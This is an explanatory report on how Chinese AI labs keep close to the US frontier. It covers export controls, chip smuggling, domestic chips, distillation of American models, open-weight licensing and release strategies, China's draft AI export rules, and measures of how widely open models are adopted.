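The November rule covers the renting of chips abroad. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can still use one in, say, Malaysia over the internet, and in April 2026 US rules generally allowed this. BIS, in its *News and Updates*, described the new rule as a way to stop companies getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. Data centers and chip exporters must now find out who owns their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require new licences, and companies with sales under way have 90 days to get them, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS notes that the rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration dropped 18 months earlier, though it restores one of that rule's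 aims. The November rule could not have had much effect on the Chinese models released so far.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's compute, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

Epoch reached the number in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. One of the two largest cases involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, though Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch discounted the cases because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.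 It then guessed that authorities and journalists catch about a quarter of smuggling and scaled the total up to 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal, by how many chips each one sells, which gives 700,000.

The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because the share of smuggling that gets detected is a guess. Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

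### Chinese-made chips

Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Chinese customers legally received around a million chips from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei's compute output would therefore fall to about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

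Chinese labs use domestic chips, but training a model on them is much harder than running a finished one. Thousands of chips must exchange data constantly for weeks during training, so a fault in one can hold up all the others. TechNode reported that MiniMax's M4 supports domestic chips, and journalists have reported that Z.ai uses Chinese-made hardware, but both reports could mean only that the finished models run on those chips. Meituan makes a much stronger claim, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models but only beginning to train them.

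### One comparison, worked through

In Epoch AI's capabilities index data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10^24 for K2.5, so Moonshot got nearly the same result with about one-eleventh of the compute.

But K2.5 came out on January 27, 2026, 173 days after GPT-5, and training methods and data had improved in the meantime. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Over 173 days, or 0.47 years, that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 6^0.47, or about 2.3. Dividing 11.4 by 2.3 leaves a factor of about 5 to explain.

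A second pair of models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, both score about 142. Claude used 3.3 × 10^25 operations and R1 used 4.0 × 10^24, a ratio of 8.3. Adjusting for the three months between them again leaves a ratio of about 5.

These numbers are uncertain, mostly on the American side. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per active weight per token. Moonshot reports about 32 billion active weights and 30 trillion tokens for K2.5, so the rule gives 5.8 × 10^24 operations, excluding reinforcement learning. OpenAI publishes neither quantity, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure "Speculative". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is also too high, by a factor of two, the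 unexplained part falls from 5 to about 2.4.

The rate of progress matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* uses a slower rate of threefold a year, which leaves a factor of nearly 7. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a far higher rate, which would leave a factor of only 1.6. One reader objected that the post's result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models would look very efficient by comparison. The reader accepted that later models can match an inefficient one with much less compute, but considered this separate from how fast the best methods improve.

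The comparison also depends on which American model is used. Epoch's speculative estimate is that Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10^26 operations to train, 86 times as many as K2.5, yet Grok 4 scores slightly lower. American labs do small training runs too: OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with slightly less compute than K2.5.

### Where the shortage is felt

Final training runs use only a small share of a lab's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps a third of that. At this rate Horinger could do all of K2.5's training operations in two or three days, and GPT-5's in about a month. Real training on Huawei's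 Ascend chips would be slower and might fail, but China has enough chips to train a model of this size.

A lab with a tenth of a rival's chips can still train a good model, but it can try fewer ideas first and serve fewer customers afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Serving customers took additional compute.

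### Cheaper designs

Mixture-of-experts models need much less computing power to train as well as to run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, while DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb DeepSeek needed about 11 times fewer operations. This difference alone accounts for the tenfold reduction in training compute from Llama 3 that Epoch credits to V3.

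V3 combined this with two other techniques. As a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token to refer back to, and with long texts this data fills up the chip's memory. DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* stores a compressed version, which lets each chip handle longer texts or more users. *Multi-token prediction* trains the model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, so it learns more from the same text.

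Scarcity probably encouraged this work. Epoch's newsletter suggests that a lab short of compute has more reason to try a risky design that could save a lot of it, while a lab with a huge training run has more to lose if the design fails. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs can use them too. If both sides adopt a technique that halves the compute needed for training, a side with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. More efficient designs therefore explain why Chinese models are good, but they explain the remaining factor of 5 only if American labs were slow to adopt them.

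Epoch also doubts that Chinese labs are better at finding such techniques. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes compute, and richer labs can hire away researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### Following a known path

A lab that follows another already knows that a result is possible, and often knows roughly how to achieve it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations for its reasoning model, R1, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

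If most of a lab's research compute goes to finding out what works, a follower can skip much of that spending, but not all of it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Knowledge also flows in both directions, especially when Chinese labs publish their weights. Epoch concludes that copying can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, though it may make up for a good part of a fivefold one.

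Chinese labs have also put more effort into post-training, which raised K3.1 Pro's scores quickly. Post-training takes much less compute than pre-training a larger model, so it suits a lab that is short of chips. But American labs do the same. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and relied on post-training to improve it.

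### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions or carry out tasks, discards the bad results, and trains a weaker "student" model to reproduce the good ones. In the original technique, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A company using a rival's API mostly gets only the text, so, as Epoch points out, "distillation" is strictly speaking the wrong word for what Chinese labs do, though it is commonly used.

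Distillation saves compute because a worked answer contains much more information than a score. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds of attempts at a problem before one succeeds, and then it learns only that this attempt was good. A student model trained on a teacher model's solution gets a correct example of every step.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents on the use of US models to train Chinese ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer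 told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

Distillation has limits. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller Qwen models, and their results on AIME, a school mathematics competition, fell with size:

| Model | Active weights | AIME | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
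| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Even the largest student lost nine points on the science questions. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. A student still needs its own reinforcement learning to become good at a wide range of tasks.

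### The accusations

After R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and 4 billion are enough to distill R1. In summer 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable's outputs to train Kimi K3, and of having access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which the export controls cover. The Next Web reported that on September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

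Distillation is common everywhere and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. When American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no specific commitments, according to a US official who knew of the exchange. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not tell companies to distill American models.

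That official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. If distillation is the main reason, Washington can blame cheating for the narrower gap and try to stop it, while Chinese developers would like credit for their own work.

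Epoch, which has less at stake, guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs by several times, but less than tenfold. That is roughly the factor of 5 left unexplained when comparing GPT-5 with K2.5, so distillation could account for all of it. But the unexplained factor could be anywhere from under 2 to nearly 7, and following a known path must also account for part of it.

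### How to tell distillation from everything else

Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be a clue to how it was trained. When CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested models on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%. American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness to distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little about them, and a model trained on it would be weak at hacking but strong in most other subjects.

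The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also appear if Moonshot had just not trained for hacking. Chinese models were also weak at hacking in 2025, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. A more convincing test would compare many skills, some that the American companies' filters block and some that they allow, to see whether Chinese models are weak only where the filters are strict. Chinese labs would need to have equal reason to train for each skill.

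The timing of a lab's progress could also help show whether it depends on distillation. If it does, its progress should slow when the company behind its teacher model cuts off access, or when the best American models stay private for longer. Its models should also pick up particular skills soon after a new teacher has them. These patterns would not be expected if the progress came from efficient architectures. The cleanest evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, and measuring how much extra compute the second version needs to catch up. Chinese labs could do this experiment but have little reason to publish the result. If a model calls itself Claude, that shows only that its training data included some of Claude's text, which could have come from ordinary web pages.

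### Do export controls slow Chinese labs down?

Supporters of the controls point to the size of the chip gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold, it could not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027. If the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the sale would also more than double China's total compute, based on ChinaTalk's estimate. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

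Critics reply that the export controls have pushed Chinese labs to use computing power more efficiently and given Huawei a protected market. Some evidence supports both points. DeepSeek was short of chips when it developed its cheaper designs, and the Chinese government turned away the H20 after Washington allowed it again. The Trump administration makes a related argument for selling the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

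But the efficiency argument is a weak case against the controls, because a lab's effective compute is its supply of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. A lab that learns to train with half the compute, but has a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have bought, ends up with a fifth as much effective compute. The controls would backfire only if scarcity produced savings that outweighed the shortage. Any savings the lab publishes also help its American competitors.

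The argument about Chinese-made chips is stronger, but mostly for the longer term. Huawei can't make enough chips now because it lacks memory, so more demand from Chinese labs won't raise its output much until Chinese memory makers expand. Epoch expects that export controls and slow growth in domestic production will keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but it is much less sure about what happens after that.

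So far, the export controls seem to have limited Chinese labs without preventing them from staying near the frontier. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch's newsletter attributes this steady lag to a gap in computing power that has also changed little. But Chinese labs had access to many smuggled chips and legally rented computing power abroad during this period, so the record doesn't show how well tighter controls would work. The November 2026 rule cuts off part of that supply. If it works, and computing power matters as much as Epoch thinks, Chinese labs should start to fall further behind during 2027.

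## Why do Chinese companies publish their weights, and will they continue?

Publishing weights gets Chinese companies users and attention that they would struggle to win by selling access alone, and it lets other people run the models on their own chips. Both advantages matter less once a company has a popular product. Several Chinese developers now keep their best model closed, publish its weights late or limit who can resell it.

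### What the companies gain

Many foreign businesses don't want to send their data to a server in China, and regulators sometimes object too. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order didn't affect copies of R1 on other companies' servers, and Microsoft and Amazon were both offering it on their own clouds within two weeks of its release.

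Outside hosts also help a developer that has too few chips to serve everyone. DeepSeek stopped accepting API payments for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it was short of servers, but people could still use R1 through other hosts. Databricks, an American data company, offers Moonshot's Kimi models on its platform, so American export controls don't limit how many Databricks customers can use them. For customers with Chinese hardware, Huawei has announced that its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

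DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has stressed that publishing helps with recruitment. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 (Waves) that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, because a closed model gives only a temporary lead and the company's real advantage is its team. He said engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and a company that shares its work attracts them. That matters to DeepSeek because it pays much less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

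In a July 2025 blog post, Moonshot engineer Justin Wong gave reputation as the first reason for publishing Kimi K2's weights, saying that a closed K2 would have attracted far less discussion. He also wrote that within a day of the release, outsiders had made K2 run on Apple computers and produced a compressed version, work that Moonshot didn't have the staff to do. Chinese labs also borrow from one another. Moonshot based K2's design on the one DeepSeek had published for V3, which saved Moonshot work but earned DeepSeek nothing.

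Low prices are another way to win customers from American companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026. The two models had the same score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but a million tokens cost $1.20 for Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 for GPT-5.2, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

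Moonshot has since given up much of that discount. K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, or $4.00 on the same mix, so the price of Moonshot's best model more than tripled in nine months. Willison noted that GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much.

The Chinese government encourages open models because it wants companies throughout the economy to use AI. Luong reports that the government subsidizes access to models, and that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. But cheap electricity helps closed models as much as open ones, and official encouragement hasn't persuaded ByteDance to publish the weights of its main models. ByteDance already has one of China's most popular chatbots, Doubao, so it has less need of the attention that publishing them would bring.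 Luong doesn't settle whether China's openness is a real preference or a way of coping with too few chips.

### The "two loops"

Luong argues that open models could give China an advantage even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks. He describes two feedback loops. In the digital loop, cheap open models attract developers, who adapt and improve them, and the improvements attract more developers. In the physical loop, companies use the models in factories, logistics networks and robots. This produces data that American labs can't easily get, and Chinese developers use it to improve their models. Export controls on chips mainly affect the digital loop, so Luong thinks China could build a lead in industrial AI even if the controls work.

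One weakness of the digital loop is that a downloaded model sends nothing back to its maker. If a bank runs Kimi on its own servers, Moonshot doesn't see the bank's requests or the model's failures. It learns only what users choose to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI can learn much more from people who use their coding agents directly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will pull ahead for this reason, possibly by running reinforcement learning directly on users' feedback.

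The physical loop has a similar problem, because the data belongs to whoever owns the factory. Beijing lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them reason to collect it, but also to withhold it or charge for it. Luong writes only that such data "may compound into advantages".

Sustaining the loops also takes money, and by 2025 wide adoption had brought the developers little. According to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, Z.ai had revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025 and spent 1.59 billion yuan on research and development, more than eight times as much. About 85% of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. MiniMax's prospectus shows revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and research spending of $180 million. Most of its revenue came from consumer apps, such as the chatbot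 Talkie, which don't depend on anyone downloading its weights.

These figures are over a year old, so they largely exclude the labs' newer coding subscriptions. But they suggest that investors were funding the digital loop because its revenue did not yet cover its costs.

### Who pays for the training?

Once a developer publishes its weights, other companies can sell access to the same model without paying to train it. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training a model, sells 500 trillion tokens and pays $1 per million tokens to run it. (All three numbers are invented.) It has to charge $2 per million tokens to break even, because training adds $1. A rival host with the same running costs can make a profit at $1.10. If the next model costs four times as much to train and sales stay the same, the developer has to charge $5 to break even, while the host can still charge $1.10.

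Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that very few companies have a financial reason to build open models now that competing at the frontier costs billions of dollars. It makes an exception for Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run their own models. The newsletter's mid-2026 forecast is that Chinese open-weight labs will be the first to run into funding trouble, possibly before the end of the year, and that their models will show the effects three to nine months later.

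One reply is that most customers would rather pay for a cheap service than set up a model themselves, especially one as large as Kimi K3. Moonshot and Z.ai sell coding plans, and Interconnects reports very high demand for them even though the models are open.

Serving an open model can also be profitable. In March 2025, DeepSeek published its costs for one day of running V3 and R1. The chips cost $87,072, at $2 an hour each. If DeepSeek had charged R1's full price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027. Its actual revenue was much lower, because the app was free, V3 was cheaper and customers got discounts at night.

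Neither point fully answers the objection, because they show only that a lab can cover the cost of running its models. It also has to pay for training, which gets more expensive with each generation. Interconnects expects new kinds of funding to appear as governments and others decide that they don't want to depend on a few private companies for AI. Alibaba, Xiaomi and Meituan can also pay for open models out of their other businesses, and Alibaba can earn money when customers run its open models on its cloud. Yet Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights, which suggests that a rich parent company isn't enough to keep a flagship model open.

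### Later releases and stricter licences

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 on the day it launched the model in July 2025. A year later, it waited 11 days after launching Kimi K3 to publish the weights, and 12 days for K3.1 Pro. During those periods, customers could buy the new model only from Moonshot or its partners. The delays are still short compared with the three months between the two models.

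The licences have changed more. Moonshot released K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition: any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3's licence keeps a version of that condition and adds a much stricter one for companies that sell access to models (Moonshot AI, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, download page).

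The new condition applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, meaning those that let outsiders send their own requests to a model or fine-tune it. If such a business and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to Kimi, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

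Most other users can ignore the condition. A bank of any size can run K3 for its own staff without an agreement, and a software company can build it into an accounting program. A startup with $5 million in revenue can even sell API access, but Amazon would need an agreement to do so. The licence therefore targets the companies that could undercut Moonshot with its own model, and gives Moonshot a way to charge them.

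K3.1 Pro has a separate licence, listed on its download page as "kimi-k3.1-pro", so a business shouldn't assume that K3's terms carry over.

Buying access from a host can bring extra restrictions. Databricks's terms call the Kimi models "proprietary" and forbid customers to use the models or their outputs to train a competing system. K3's own licence contains no such ban. American companies have accused Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of using Claude to train a competing system.

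### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could also restrict open releases. In July 2026, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. It would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover AI that writes and alters malicious code, models trained on the most sensitive national data,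 and powerful agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

The restrictions on large models matter more for open release. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the core technology of a model would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

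Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the top ten. The training threshold of 10^26 operations is much harder to reach. By the rule of six operations per active weight per token, pre-training K3.1 Pro would reach it only if Moonshot used about 160 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as it reported for K2.5.

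Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how the model reaches foreign users. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) and the commerce ministry's answers to journalists (2026) describe the following rules for restricted models.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other hosted software | Not covered |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Not covered |
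| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| Publishing new weights | Automatic licence |
| Installing the model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installing an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

The exemption for public technology covers only weights that are already public. A new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so the release itself counts as an export and needs a licence if the model is above a threshold. The ministry promises to grant these licences automatically, almost as soon as a company files. But once companies have to apply, officials could start refusing some applications without setting up a new system.

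The draft seems aimed more at foreign takeovers than at open release. 荣 connects it to Manus, a maker of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The ministry cites misuse as one reason for the controls and says they do not target any particular country.

A temporary rule took effect on the day the ministries published the draft. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and they must also register transfers already under way, according to the ministry's statement in Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Public consultation closed on November 15, and the registration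 requirement lasts until the final list takes effect.

The temporary rule does not seem to have slowed Moonshot. It published K3.1 Pro's weights on the date it had promised, less than three weeks after the rule took effect, although the model is well above the rule's size threshold.

So far, commercial pressure looks like a bigger threat to open release than the government does. Chinese companies will probably keep publishing small models, which bring them users and cost relatively little to train. They are more likely to release the weights of their flagship models late, with conditions for resellers, or not at all, particularly if customers will pay American prices for those models.

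## How fast does open release spread frontier capabilities?

Anyone with a fast internet connection can download an open model within hours of its release. Running the largest ones takes expensive servers, so most people either pay a hosting company by the token or wait for a smaller model that does nearly as well. *Diffusion* can mean that more people are able to obtain a capability, that more can afford to run it, or that more actually use it, and these happen at very different speeds.

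### Downloading and running Kimi K3

Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes and take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. They are larger than the 1.4 terabytes expected at half a byte per weight because Moonshot stored only the expert blocks that compactly, according to Runpod, which rents out AI chips.

All of those weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. Eight Nvidia B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes in total, which is slightly too little. The smallest single server that can hold them has eight newer B300s, which leaves about 800 gigabytes for the text the model is processing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 chips or more, because a large group of chips serves many users more efficiently.

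A user on Hugging Face ran K3 on two servers with eight older H200 chips each. It generated 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, so a 10,000-token answer would take about ten minutes. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to 147 tokens a second, or about 530,000 an hour. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the price DeepSeek used in its accounts, a million tokens would cost about $60 at that higher rate, four times the $15 Moonshot charges per million output tokens for K3.

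A better setup reduces the cost a lot. NVIDIA's own deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, reports about 1,460 tokens a second from 16 GB300 chips, roughly ten times what the user got from 16 H200s. But a company that runs its own copy will usually save money only if it keeps the chips busy. Otherwise its reason for doing so is more likely to be privacy or freedom from a provider's rules.

One Hugging Face user's cheapest practical suggestion for running K3 was a cluster of 16 small Nvidia desktop machines, for about $100,000. Another user thought that ordinary server processors costing at least $10,000 might manage 5 tokens a second. These are forum estimates, but they suggest that a small company or a well-funded criminal group could run K3 privately, while most individuals could not run it at a useful speed.

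### Smaller models catch up

As smaller models improve, people need less powerful hardware to run capable ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Models of this size are now common. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released on April 24, 2026. It takes up 34.9 GiB at one byte per weight, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), so it would fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card at half a byte per weight.

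The same thing happens with server-sized models. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, with about 750 billion weights, was among the best open models. By November, an open model half that size, needing half as much memory, came close to it on agent tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its model with 375 billion weights led the open models it was compared with, including GLM-5.2, on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools. It came second to GLM-5.2 on five other agent benchmarks.

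"The same performance" here means similar scores on particular tests, so a small model that matches an older large one on a benchmark may still contain much less knowledge.

### Who uses the models

Chinese models lead on most public measures of adoption. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including automated ones, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models. China had overtaken the United States in summer 2025. China's share is smaller across the whole Hugging Face site, where about half of downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country (Hugging Face, 2026).

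Paid usage is consistent with this. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens its customers buy from each model. Chinese models accounted for 60% of U.S. business token usage there in July, according to Bloomberg figures cited in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The article also cites another estimate that the share was below 10% a year earlier.

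| Measure | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 open language models, total to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads across Hugging Face, over a year | 41% | Hugging Face |
| New derivative models, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Tokens from the leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% | Lambert and Brand |
| US companies' tokens on OpenRouter, open and closed models, July 2026 | about 60% | eWeek |

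Downloads are a poor guide to who has frontier capabilities, because most are of small models. Models with more than 70 billion weights accounted for only 3% of downloads, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). An old model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines and can't generate text, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Moonshot, which makes some of the most capable open models, had about one fifty-fifth as many downloads as Qwen.

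Download counts are also noisy. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 a year, while a bank that downloads Kimi once and serves it to 10,000 employees adds one. Downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, aren't included.

This last gap has already produced a misleading comparison. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compared Alibaba's own figure of 3 billion with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but the American figures cover only Hugging Face. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, pointed out that Qwen's total there was 2.045 billion. That is still nearly five times Google's total.

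People make *derivative models* by training or adapting an existing model. This takes more effort than downloading one, so derivative counts are a better indicator of influence than download counts. Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. But Lambert and Brand count any derivative with more than five downloads, so some may have almost no users. Totals also depend on what counts as a derivative. Alibaba says Qwen has more than 300,000, while theCUBE Research gives about 151,000.

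OpenRouter's figures are closer to real use than download counts are, and the two can differ sharply. Meta's models fell from 37% of open-model tokens in January 2025 to none by August, yet Llama still had the second-highest download total of any family in March 2026. But OpenRouter's rankings can change quickly after a release. Tunguz observes that new models attract large-scale testing, and Xiaomi went from zero to 27% of open-model tokens within about a month of releasing MiMo-V2-Flash.

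Token counts also overstate the commercial size of cheap models. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that premium companies' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much. If Chinese models supply 60% of tokens and all other tokens cost ten times as much, the Chinese share of spending is only 13%. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese open models grew to more than half of usage.

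More importantly, OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch between models. Its figures leave out companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or run Qwen on their own servers. The 60% therefore describes American companies that use OpenRouter, not American business in general.

American open models are also popular in some size ranges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as any other model with between 100 and 250 billion parameters.

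### UK AISI's study of hacking

Many governments worry about the spread of hacking ability. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models and estimated that the open models lagged by 4 to 7 months. The institute's earlier internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

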